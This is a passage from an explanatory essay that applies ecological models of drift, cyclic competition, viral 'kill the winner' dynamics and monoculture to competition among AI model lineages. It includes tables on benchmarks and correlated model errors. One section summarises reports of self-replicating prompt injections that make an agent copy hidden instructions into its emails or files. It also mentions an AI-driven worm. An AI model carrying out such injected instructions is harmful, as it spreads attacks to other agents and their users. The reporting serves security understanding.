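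Another problem was how long the theory predicted species would last. Matthews and Whittaker cite an estimate that a songbird species with 14 million members would take more than 86 million years to die out by drift, far longer than such species seem to last. Later versions of the theory, in which new species form gradually, give more realistic lifetimes.

### How long drift takes

The simplest answer comes from the Moran model, which the statistician Patrick Moran proposed in 1958. Suppose N customers each use one of two equally good lineages. At each step, a random customer reconsiders and adopts the lineage that another random customer uses. N steps make one round, in which each customer reconsiders once on average.

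A lineage's share is equally likely to rise or fall by 1/N at any step, so it wanders. Once it reaches zero, nobody is left to copy that lineage from, and it is gone for good. Sood, Antal and Redner (2007) derive the average time until this happens to one of the two in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks*. If one lineage starts with share p, the number of rounds is

T = N × [p ln(1/p) + (1 − p) ln(1/(1 − p))]

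From an even split this comes to N ln 2, or about 0.69N. Each lineage's chance of being the survivor equals its starting share.

Now give one lineage a small advantage s, so that its rival's customers reconsider 1 + s times as often as its own. With r = 1 + s, a favoured lineage that starts with share p takes over with probability

(1 − r^(−Np)) / (1 − r^(−N))

| Independent choosers | Rounds until one of two equal lineages is gone | Chance that a lineage with a 1% advantage wins from an even split |
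|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 52% |
| 100 | 69 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 690 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 690,000 | Nearly 100% |

Drift outweighs an advantage only if the advantage is smaller than roughly 1/N, where N is the number of buyers choosing among the lineages. This threshold is 5% with 20 buyers and 0.1% with 1,000. *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems* reports the objection that even slight differences between individuals would invalidate all of neutral theory's predictions. The objection is about right for a large forest but too strict for a market with 20 buyers.

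### Counting choosers instead of copies

N in these formulas is the number of independent decisions, so a company that runs 10,000 instances and replaces them all with a single decision counts once.

Biologists measure how strongly chance affects a population with its effective size, which is the size of an idealised population that would drift as fast as the real one. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty, 2022) calculates it for habits that people copy from each other. If a thousand people all learn from the same 20 role models, the effective size is 20, and if they all learn from one person, it is 1. So the choices of a million developers who follow the advice of the same 20 reviewers would drift about as fast as those of 20 developers who ignored reviews.

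Large contracts also reduce the effective number. Sood and colleagues give a formula for networks in which some members have more links than others, and it carries over to customers if their influence is proportional to their spending, k:

Nₑ = (sum of all k)² / (sum of all k²)

Suppose one government agency accounts for 30% of spending and 700 small firms account for 0.1% each. The formula gives an effective number of about 11 customers, although there are 701.

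Default settings can concentrate influence even more. In one of Sood and colleagues' examples, everyone is connected only to a single hub. If the hub alone holds one opinion and everyone else holds the other, everyone ends up with the hub's opinion half the time. A phone maker that chooses the default assistant for its users is in a similar position if few of them change the setting.

A young market also has few choosers, so chance matters most at that stage. Deffner and colleagues describe a population of 1,000 that shrank to 10 members ten generations ago and has since recovered, but still has an effective size of only about 92.

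### Close scores and prices

When two models have nearly the same prices and their benchmark scores differ by one point, that gap doesn't translate directly into s, which measures how much more readily customers leave one lineage than the other. If nobody notices the gap, s is zero, but even a gap of a tenth of a point could produce a large s if many customers always choose whichever model tops a leaderboard.

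With a million independent users, drift would determine which of two lineages survives only if the two were matched more closely than any benchmark can measure. Even then, if each user reconsidered once a month, drift would take about 58,000 years to eliminate one. With 20 large buyers who each reconsidered once a year, it would take about 14 years.

Both periods are far longer than the time between model releases. Each release opens a new gap in quality or price, and on OpenRouter the leading model has usually held its place for only a few months. So two lineages with equal scores today are unlikely to stay equal long enough for drift to eliminate one, unless there are very few choosers.

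### Copying what is popular

People who copy a random customer choose popular lineages more often, but only in proportion to each lineage's share of users, so the process is still neutral. Neutrality fails when people favour common choices more than proportionally. In Deffner and colleagues' model, the chance of choosing a lineage is proportional to its share raised to a power. With a power of 1.5, a lineage that has 60% of users gets about 65% of new choices, so its lead grows until almost everyone uses it. With a power of 0.5, it gets 55%, and its lead shrinks.

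Hugging Face may encourage the first pattern by letting visitors sort models by downloads, likes or trending status (*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, 2025). An experiment with songs shows how strong an effect such a list can have. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts built an online music market with 48 songs by unknown bands. They assigned participants (14,341, according to *Of Songs and Men*) to separate "worlds", each with its own download counts.

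In *Predictability in an 'Unpredictable' Artificial Cultural Market*, Ormerod and Glass (2009) list the results for 18 worlds. An even split would have given each song 2.1% of downloads.

| What participants saw | Share of downloads won by the top song |
|---|---|
| No information about other people's choices | 3.6–4.9% |
| Download counts, unsorted | 5.4–9.7% |
| Songs sorted by download count | 12.8–19.3% |

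The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In four of the eight worlds with sorted lists, the eventual winner was already the sole leader after 4–5% of the downloads, when it had only 7 to 13 downloads. If several AI models are about equally good, one might likewise gain a small early lead by luck, which a sorted list then preserves.

Sorting by quality would remove most of the luck, but the market would still be concentrated. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) finds that a market sorted this way becomes predictable and converges on "blockbusters". A perfectly accurate leaderboard could therefore eliminate a lineage that is nearly as good as the leader faster than drift would.

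### Tests of random copying

Whether people appear to copy at random depends on whether researchers test a snapshot or a record over time. In *A Simple Generative Model of Collective Online Behaviour*, Gleeson, Cellai and colleagues (2013) analysed hourly installations of 2,705 Facebook apps in the summer of 2007. Simulated users who copied recent installations, with a memory of about 50 hours, reproduced both the apps' final popularity and their growth. A memory of five hours gave much the same final popularity but the wrong growth. Simulated users who followed all-time popularity matched the data poorly. However, the successful model took each app's first week from the data, so it doesn't explain how new apps first caught on.

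A longer record overturned the neutral explanation for baby names. Earlier studies had looked at how many names were common or rare and could not rule out random copying. *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* (Newberry and Plotkin, 2021) instead followed American names from 1935 onwards. Names given to about 1 in 10,000 babies grew by 1.4% a year, while names given to more than 1 in 100 declined by 1.6%. Random copying would not produce this pattern. *Inferring processes of cultural transmission* (2017) also rejects neutrality, for names in South Australia, but suggests a bias against new names.

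Newberry and Plotkin found that the rarest pedigree dog breeds grew by 16% a year. This growth could reflect negative frequency dependence, which protects rare competitors, but it could also reflect a preference for new breeds. Breeds also rose and fell in fads, and a simulation in which owners simply preferred newer breeds reproduced both patterns. If novelty explains the growth, an old AI lineage that had become rare would not benefit from the same effect.

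Software packages fit random growth better. *Empirical Tests of Zipf's law Mechanism In Open Source Linux Distribution* (Maillart, Sornette and colleagues, 2008) counted the links to each package in the Debian version of Linux, where a link means that another package depends on it. Packages gained links roughly in proportion to those they already had, with large random variation. This doesn't show whether better packages grew faster, and a link records a programmer's decision rather than a user's.

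*Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) reports that 249 of 714,018 AI models accounted for 80% of downloads. This is weak evidence that the popular models are better, because random copying made some apps far more popular than others in Gleeson and colleagues' simulations, even when all started equal. *Learning From the Best* (2026) offers better evidence against pure chance. It found that, among 66,909 models on Hugging Face, popular ones had longer documentation and more code examples than unpopular ones, although developers may document a model better once it has succeeded.

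Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest model families in their data grew in S-curves, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. In a neutral model, a family's growth depends on its size, not its age, so this pattern suggests that families go out of date.

No published study seems to have tested AI models the way Newberry and Plotkin tested names, but the data may be good enough to try. *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses monthly downloads for six leading developers of open models from November 2023 to July 2025. Researchers would have to filter the download counts, because *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) warns that outdated automatic software keeps downloading old models that nobody really uses.

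### What new entrants change

If no new lineages enter, one of two nearly identical lineages will eventually disappear. Their similarity can delay this for a very long time but can't prevent it, because drift is no more likely to help a rare lineage recover than to shrink it further.

New entrants can keep the number of lineages up even as individual lineages disappear. *Cultural Transmission on the Taskscape* gives the balance between loss and arrival as θ = 2Nₑμ, where Nₑ is the effective number of choosers and μ is the chance that a choice introduces a new lineage. This is Hubbell's formula with choosers in place of trees. In this model, two randomly picked customers use the same lineage with probability 1/(1 + θ). If one choice in 100 introduces a new lineage, that probability is 71% when Nₑ is 20 and 5% when Nₑ is 1,000.

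AI probably doesn't get that benefit from a larger market. Anyone can invent a baby name, but few organisations can afford to train a competitive model from scratch, so the number of new lineages doesn't grow in proportion to the number of customers. If a market of 1,000 independent customers gets one new lineage every ten rounds, μ is 0.0001 and the probability rises to 83%. Fine-tuned copies of existing models arrive much more often, but they don't add to the variety of base models.

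Steady entry also produces turnover at the top, even if no entrant is better than the lineages it replaces. *Turnover Rate of Popularity Charts in Neutral Models* (2011) examines a rule that a chart of the y most popular items gains about y√μ new ones at each update, where μ is the innovation rate. With μ at 1%, a top ten would gain about one new item per update. The rule is approximate and fails in the Moran model, but it shows why a change of leader doesn't prove that the new leader is better.

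A slightly better entrant can still die out by chance. In a very large market, a lineage with a 1% advantage and a single customer has only about a 1% chance of taking over, because it will probably lose that customer before it gains many more. If it starts with 100 customers, its chance is 63%. An established company that can switch its existing users to a new lineage can skip the stage at which most entrants would die out.

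## Can rock-paper-scissors competition keep several lineages alive?

Several lineages might persist without new entrants if none of them is best overall. If lineage A displaces B, B displaces C and C displaces A, as in rock-paper-scissors, then whichever becomes common is exposed to a rival that beats it. Ecologists call this intransitive competition.

Competition for a single limiting resource can't produce a rock-paper-scissors cycle. If A has a lower R* than B, and B a lower R* than C, then A also has a lower R* than C. A cycle requires some other interaction, such as direct harm between competitors. *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains* reports that cycles seem rare in animals, more common in plants and widespread in microbes, whose toxins often kill some rival strains but not others.

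Buyers with different priorities can also produce a cycle. Suppose a firm has three departments, which rank three models from best to worst as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two departments prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) describes how the same kind of cycle can arise among people who rate chatbots' answers. If the firm has to license one model for everybody, a majority of departments will always want to replace it. If each department buys its own, all three models survive, but only because each has a separate niche.

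### The May–Leonard model

In 1975 Robert May and Warren Leonard extended the Lotka–Volterra equations to three competitors in a cycle:

dN₁/dt = N₁ × (1 − N₁ − αN₂ − βN₃)

dN₂/dt = N₂ × (1 − N₂ − αN₃ − βN₁)

dN₃/dt = N₃ × (1 − N₃ − αN₁ − βN₂)

Each lineage limits its own growth with strength 1, one rival's with strength α (below 1) and the other's with strength β (above 1). Suppose lineage 1 has filled the environment, so that N₁ = 1. If lineage 2 is rare, it shrinks, because its growth rate, 1 − β, is negative. If lineage 3 is rare, it grows, because its rate, 1 − α, is positive. So lineage 1 beats 2, lineage 3 beats 1 and, by the same reasoning, lineage 2 beats 3.

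All three competitors are in balance when each has a population of 1/(1 + α + β). According to *Stability of oscillations in the spatially extended May-Leonard model* (2025), this balance is stable if α + β < 2 and unstable if α + β > 2.

The threshold comes from comparing losses with recoveries. A lineage that has just lost the lead shrinks at the rate β − 1 while the lineage that beat it is on top. Then the third lineage takes over, and the first loser recovers at the rate 1 − α, because it beats the new leader. If α is 0.6 and β is 1.2, it shrinks at 0.2 and recovers at 0.4, so the swings die down and each lineage settles at about 0.36. If α is 0.7 and β is 1.6, it shrinks at 0.6 and recovers at only 0.3. Recovery then takes about twice as long as the decline did, so each leader stays on top about twice as long as the one before. Suppose the environment can hold a million instances of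 one lineage, and the first leader stays on top for 10 units of time:

| Time the leader stays on top | Lowest number reached by the lineage it displaced |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 6 |
| 40 | 0.00004 |

In a real population, the last figure means extinction. Two lineages then remain, and one of them beats the other. *Heteroclinic cycling and extinction in May-Leonard models with demographic stochasticity* (2021) reports that May and Leonard themselves called the ever-widening cycles biological "nonsense". When the model includes chance, the outcome can be a single survivor, no survivors or a lasting cycle.

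The outcome in the last row is less final for AI lineages. An owner who had kept the weights could restart a lineage once the rival it beats was dominant, and so keep the cycle going even when α + β is above 2. Most of the time, nearly all running instances would still belong to one lineage.

### Bacteria on a plate and in a flask

In 2002 the biologist Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested a rock-paper-scissors cycle with three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. One strain makes a toxin that kills the second, sensitive strain. The third strain resists the toxin, but the mutation that protects it also impairs its nutrient uptake, so the sensitive strain outgrows it. The resistant strain outgrows the toxin-maker because producing the toxin slows the toxin-maker's growth.

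Kerr's team grew the three together for a week, about 66 generations, and moved a small sample to fresh food every day. In the first treatment, the bacteria lived on the surface of a plate. The team transferred them by pressing the plate onto velvet and then pressing a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which kept every patch in position. In the second, the bacteria lived in a shaken flask. The third also used plates, but the team pressed each one onto the velvet several times at random angles, which scrambled the patches.

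All three strains remained abundant on the undisturbed plates. In the flask and on the scrambled plates, only the resistant strain was still detectable at the end. Mixing, rather than some other difference between liquid and solid food, therefore caused the loss of diversity.

On an undisturbed plate, the toxin reaches only nearby cells. Toxin-makers spread into patches of sensitive cells, sensitive cells into patches of resistant ones, and resistant cells into patches of toxin-makers, so no strain's gains last. In a mixed population, the toxin reaches sensitive cells everywhere and wipes them out. The resistant strain, having lost the only rival that could outgrow it, then displaces the toxin-makers.

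Kerr's team stopped after a week because many sensitive cells had mutated into new resistant ones, which the theory did not allow for. Evidence from outside the laboratory is more disputed. Benjamin Kirkup and Margaret Riley reported a similar cycle in the intestines of mice, but The Scientist's *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors* noted that other researchers were unconvinced.

A market where any customer can switch to any model is more like the flask than the plate. A cycle among AI lineages would be more likely to last if borders or contracts kept parts of the market separate.

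### The Red Queen

Competitors can also keep replacing each other without a cycle. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that organisms must keep evolving just to maintain their fitness relative to others, because their surroundings keep changing (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026, *Digital Red Queen*). The name comes from the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay where she is.

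In the Elo system, which chess players use to measure skill, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of games. If two equally rated lineages both gain 100 points a year, each still wins half its games against the other. If one stops improving while the other keeps gaining, it wins 36% after a year and 24% after two.

In a rock-paper-scissors cycle, an old type can return unchanged because another type will eventually beat the one that displaced it, whereas in an arms race each new version beats all earlier ones, so old types never return. Several lineages may survive an arms race, but only if they improve at similar rates, and a lineage that falls behind gains no advantage from becoming rare. Matches between the current leader and old versions can help distinguish a cycle from an arms race.

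### Programs trained against each other

DeepMind built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a game full of strategies and counter-strategies. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain that programs trained only against themselves may cycle through strategies indefinitely. They set up a league in which the main agents trained against all past players as well as themselves, while other agents looked for weaknesses to exploit. The league produced almost 900 players in 44 days.

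Vinyals and colleagues then calculated which mixture of players was hardest to exploit at each point in training. The mixture consisted mostly of recent players, though one player from day 20 stayed in it for five days before being completely dominated by newer agents. This looks like an arms race, though the designers had chosen the training method partly to prevent cycles.

The size of the cycles also depends on skill. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) studied nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II. For most of the games, they generated about 1,000 programs of varying strength, including some that tried to lose. They found a mixture of programs that no other program could beat on average, set its members aside as the top layer, and repeated the process with the rest. A large layer means that many programs of similar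 strength counter each other.

The layers were largest at intermediate skill and shrank as skill increased further. Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, but these strategies are very weak. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same spinning-top shape in records of online chess. If AI lineages compete in a similar way, cycles should matter less as the lineages improve.

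Kumar and colleagues tested what happens when each new program has to beat earlier ones. They used Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. In each round, the language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote and altered programs, and an algorithm kept the best. Some runs tested each new program only against the previous winner, and others against up to ten previous winners.

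The longer history produced 77% fewer three-way cycles. That figure doesn't measure how common cycles were among all possible trios. In 96 separate runs, the programs also became better at fighting 317 unfamiliar programs written by people. Their behaviour became more alike, though their code did not. This convergence was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs. *VGC-Bench* (2025) likewise found that match results between Pokémon-playing agents became more transitive as the agents trained with more teams.

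### Chatbots in games and in votes

Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, report 147,015 matches between 39 language models at ten games. Their ratings assign each model a single strength within each game, so they can't reveal a cycle inside one game. But a cycle can appear when one combines several games. In this table, only ratings in the same column are comparable:

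| Model | Chess | Checkers | Dots and Boxes | All ten games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1,215 | 889 | 252 | 178 |
| Grok 4.6 | 810 | 548 | 494 | 192 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 622 | 1,075 | 428 | 178 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,648 | 1,375 | 995 | 424 |

Gemini 3 Flash Preview rates higher than Grok 4.6 in chess and checkers. Grok 4.6 rates higher than Claude Opus 4.8 in chess and Dots and Boxes, and Claude Opus 4.8 rates higher than Gemini 3 Flash Preview in checkers and Dots and Boxes. A buyer who judged the models by these three games would therefore find no best choice. With 39 models there are 9,139 possible trios, so one example is weak evidence of how common such cycles are.

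The differences in overall skill are much larger. Across all ten games, the three models in the cycle are within 15 points of each other, which corresponds to a win rate of at most about 52%. Gemini 4 Carbon leads them by more than 230 points, or a win rate of about 79%. It beats all three in every column, so adding it to the buyer's options removes the problem.

Votes on chatbots' answers show a similar pattern. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare two anonymous models' answers and choose the better one. If A beats B by odds of two to one, and B beats C by two to one, a single score for each model implies that A beats C by four to one. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, measured how far the votes departed from this rule. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, the cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in the odds, against an average of 2.5% expected from chance alone.

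Even this small excess could arise without a rock-paper-scissors cycle. If A beat C by three to one instead of four to one, the votes would break the rule even though A was still the best. Xing found no individual cycle that could be distinguished from chance. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examines another set of Arena votes, in which GPT-4 beat every other selected model head to head, although the preferences as a whole did not form a consistent order.

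*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger record of 1.8 million votes. Methods that allowed for cycles or other complex patterns improved predictions of new votes by at most about 0.02%. The clearest departures from a single ranking involved related models. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models. Correcting for such cases hardly changed the leaderboard.

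### Would an all-rounder end the cycle?

Suppose a fourth lineage enters the May–Leonard model and beats each of the other three in pairwise competition. If α + β is above 2, it displaces them all, because it can grow whichever one is dominant and none of them can grow against it. If α + β is below 2, the three together may keep out a lineage that is only slightly better than each. With α at 0.6 and β at 1.2, their combined population is 1.07, more than any of them could reach alone. The newcomer can then enter only if each unit of rival population limits its growth less than about 0.93 times as much as a unit of its own population does.

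A player who can use all three strategies wins reliably only by recognising the opponent's strategy in time to switch. Choosing at random without knowing the opponent's choice only breaks even on average. Combining strategies can also be a disadvantage. The toxin-making bacteria, for example, both make the toxin and resist it, but they grow more slowly than the strain that only resists it.

Both obstacles are probably smaller for AI lineages. One set of weights can hold many skills, and a developer can study a rival's product before responding to it. In Core War, one evolved program combined two standard strategies by copying itself and planting instructions that crash its opponents. But another evolved program, which Kumar and colleagues chose as an example of strong performance, still lost to about 15% of the human-written programs.

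How large an advantage an all-rounder needs depends on whether its rivals can change. Czarnecki and colleagues found that cycles did not shrink with skill in Blotto, a game where players divide their forces among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. Suppose three AI developers each divide six units of research effort among three markets:

| Developer | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 |
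|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Developers A, B and C each divide six units among three markets. A beats B in two of the markets, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. A fourth developer with 6.3 units, only 5% more, can put 2.1 into each market and beat each of the three in two markets. But any of them could then beat the newcomer by putting three units into each of two markets and abandoning the third. To be safe against every division of six units, the fourth developer would need nine units, 50% more than each rival.

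## Does being the most common lineage make it vulnerable?

A lineage that outcompetes every rival may still not displace them if it has enemies that become more common as it does. This may be how viruses keep some ocean bacteria from taking over, an idea biologists call "kill the winner".

### How viruses hold a winner back

The model goes back to Thingstad and Lignell (1997), in *Theoretical models for the control of bacterial growth rate*. They assumed that single-celled predators limit the total number of bacteria, and suggested that viruses determine how many types share that total. In the simplest version, each type of bacterium has its own virus. Let H be the number of bacteria of one type in a litre of water and V the number of their viruses. Infections happen at a rate φ, each one adds β viruses on balance, and viruses disappear at a rate δ. (This β has nothing to do with the competition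 coefficient.) Then

dV/dt = βφHV − δV

The viruses hold steady when βφH equals δ, so the number of hosts settles at

H = δ/(βφ)

The host's steady abundance does not depend on its growth rate, because bacteria that multiply faster feed more viruses, which kill them faster. If g is the host's growth rate after all losses other than viral killing, the host population holds steady when V = g/φ. A type that grows twice as fast therefore carries twice as many viruses but is no more common.

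*A theoretical analysis of how strain-specific viruses can control microbial species diversity* (Thingstad, Våge and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a virus holds its host at 19 million cells per litre, although the nutrient could support 400 million. The host uses less than 5% of the nutrient and leaves the rest for other types. About 20 types could live on the same nutrient if each had its own equally effective virus. This doesn't violate the exclusion principle, because each virus counts as another limiting factor. A type with fewer than 19 million cells per litre can't sustain its virus, so it has a chance to recover.

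The model requires specialised viruses, because a virus that killed every type equally would give a rare type no advantage. In simulations from *From kill the winner to eliminate the winner in open phage-bacteria systems* (Marantos, Mitarai and Sneppen, 2022), a virus that infected both fast- and slow-growing bacteria sometimes eliminated even the fastest. The viruses must also multiply on their hosts, so that attacks increase as the host population grows.

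Resistance must also have a drawback, or the resistant strain can displace the sensitive one. Thingstad and colleagues note that resistant mutants often take over quickly in simple laboratory cultures. If resistance slows growth, the two strains can coexist, with the virus limiting the sensitive strain and the nutrient limiting the resistant one.

*Coevolution Maintains Diversity in the Stochastic "Kill the Winner" Model* (2017) found that, even then, random fluctuations wiped out one type after another unless the bacteria and viruses kept evolving.

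### Evidence from the sea

Fast-growing marine bacteria seem to be more vulnerable to viruses and predators. *Trade-Offs between Competitive Ability and Resistance to Top-Down Control in Marine Microbes* reports that the types that grew fastest without these enemies had the highest death rates when exposed to them. The pattern was stronger with both viruses and predators than with predators alone.

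A more detailed test gave a mixed result. For *An Explicit Test of Kill the Winner*, Connors, Coker and colleagues (2026) ran 25 experiments over two Antarctic summers. They diluted seawater with filtered water that contained either no predators or neither predators nor viruses. Greater dilution meant that each bacterium met fewer of them, so the change in growth indicated how many bacteria they killed. Viruses killed the fast-growing *Marinomonas* at high rates after algal blooms, but many other fast growers had only moderate losses. *Pelagibacter*, a slow grower, was among the most heavily attacked. Connors and colleagues therefore prefer the phrase "kill select winners".

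Other biologists doubt the mechanism itself. *'Boom-and-busted' dynamics of phytoplankton–virus interactions explain the paradox of the plankton* argues that predators are rarely selective enough to single out the winner. *Temporal turnover of viral biodiversity and functional potential in intertidal wetlands* found fewer viruses per host when hosts were abundant. This fits a rival model, "piggyback the winner", in which viruses lie dormant inside common hosts instead of killing them.

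SAR11, the group of marine bacteria that includes *Pelagibacter*, often dominates the open ocean although viruses infect it. Thingstad and colleagues suggest that such a group can be very common in total, even when each of its many strains is limited by its own viruses, if resistance slows growth only slightly. An AI lineage might likewise stay dominant if its versions differed enough that no single attack worked on all of them.

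### Does AI have such attackers?

People who attack AI systems have a reason to prefer large lineages. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 to develop and earns $10 from each instance it reaches. It is profitable only against a lineage with more than 10,000 instances, so smaller lineages are safer. But attackers wouldn't shrink a larger lineage to 10,000 instances, because an AI instance, unlike a host killed by a virus, can keep running after someone has used it to steal data. The lineage shrinks only if customers leave or operators shut instances down.

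Self-copying text is closer to a virus. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Some injections make the agent copy the instructions into its own emails or files, where other agents may read them. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal testing system found such injections in simulated environments, with no effect outside them.

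Resistance may barely reduce an AI lineage's competitiveness, though. According to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026), researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL nearly stopped such text from spreading between agents with a one-paragraph warning. If a short warning is enough protection, the most common lineage can use one without losing its lead.

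An attacker that adapts to each target wouldn't give rare lineages an advantage either. Fortune (2026) describes an experimental computer worm from the University of Toronto that used AI reasoning to find different weaknesses as it spread. In a week it exploited nearly three-quarters of a simulated company network. The worm attacks computers regardless of which AI lineage their owners use.

### Three costs of monoculture

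A monoculture is a population in which one lineage, or its close relatives, does nearly all the work. Attackers may concentrate on that lineage, a single flaw can affect every copy at once, and people lose the chance to check its work against that of an independent lineage. Of these problems, only concentrated attacks directly make a lineage less successful because it is common.

When a lineage becomes more common, a flaw shared by all its copies can do more damage to society without increasing the risk to each customer. Suppose one lineage has 90,000 instances and another has the remaining 10,000, and each has a 1% chance per year of a flaw that disables all its copies. Customers of both face the same 1% risk, so it gives them no reason to switch to the rarer lineage. But society faces a 1% chance each year of losing 90% of its AI capacity at once. This example leaves out how fast a lineage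 could restore its copies.

Losing independent checks also harms some people who didn't choose the most common lineage. The loss helps a rare lineage only if customers will pay for a second opinion.

### Two firms and one algorithm

A shared source of judgement can do harm even without a sudden failure, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same list of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

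Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's own evaluator ranks the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the average value of a firm's hire is:

| This firm uses | The other firm uses its own evaluator | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
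| The algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gets 1.236, less than the 1.241 they would get if both relied on their own evaluators. The firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice, when a fresh evaluator might have found someone better.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that under this ranking model, for any level of accuracy in the firms' own evaluators, there is a better algorithm that both firms would choose even though doing so would leave them jointly worse off.

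In the same example, a firm whose rival used the algorithm would do better with its own evaluator if the algorithm ranked the best candidate first less than about 59.3% of the time. So independence can protect a rare source of advice, but here it makes up for a difference in accuracy of only about two percentage points.

The harm is often small. In an example with three firms and four candidates, Kleinberg and Raghavan found average values of 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another example the loss was about 4%, and under some ranking models there was none. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos later proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) that firms acting in their own interest always achieve at least half of the best possible total, as long as the advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If the advice is systematically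 biased, the loss may have no limit.

### How independent are different language models?

In the hiring example, the firms' own evaluators make mistakes independently, but language models from different developers often make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

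They also simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms judged independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere, but when each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

Correlated errors reduce the value of a panel. If k models have errors with an average correlation r, the panel is worth roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used this formula for nine models from seven families. The table compares that panel with those of Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and with correlations from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) and *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), for which the votes follow from the same formula.

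| Panel | Correlation of errors | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models judging how sentences relate (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Ten judges made from five small open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as forecasters (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.2 |
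| Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks (*Response drift across frontier large language models*) | 0.12 | 1.8 |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* puts the typical correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three forecasters would count as about 2.1 independent votes. The last row is an exception, and other models in the same comparison had an average correlation of 0.90.

Agreement between models can therefore mislead. All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, which would almost never happen with independent judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, compared with 91% for the best single model. For 98% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote couldn't show which one.

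Using different models still helps somewhat. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that errors on estimation problems correlated at 0.91 between repeated answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by patterns in the text they produced. Beyond-chance agreement on wrong answers was about half as strong in the least similar pairs as in the most similar ones.

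Models may share more errors as they improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they had different designs and developers. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90% to 91.5% on one dataset and from 67% to 71% on another. On the first dataset, however, three of the leading models by themselves reached 93%. If only leading models survive in the market, people could lose much of the benefit of independent checking even while several lineages coexist.

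These tests measure wrong answers, not security flaws. Two models that give the same wrong answer about Colombian law won't necessarily be vulnerable to the same attack.

### When defence cancels the advantage of being rare

A large lineage attracts more attacks, but it can also put more resources into defence. Finding and fixing a flaw takes roughly the same work whether 10,000 or 90,000 instances share it, so the larger lineage needs less work per instance.

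A simple invented model shows how these forces balance. Suppose the leader has nine times as many instances as its rival, and attackers design nine attacks against the leader for every one against the rival. Anyone with a working attack can reuse it on every copy, so the danger to each instance depends on how many attacks exist. Some fraction τ of the attacks designed for one lineage also work on the other. If D₁ and D₂ are the strengths of the leader's and the rival's defences, the danger to each instance is

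leader: (9 + τ)/D₁

rival: (1 + 9τ)/D₂

With the rival's defence set at 1, this gives:

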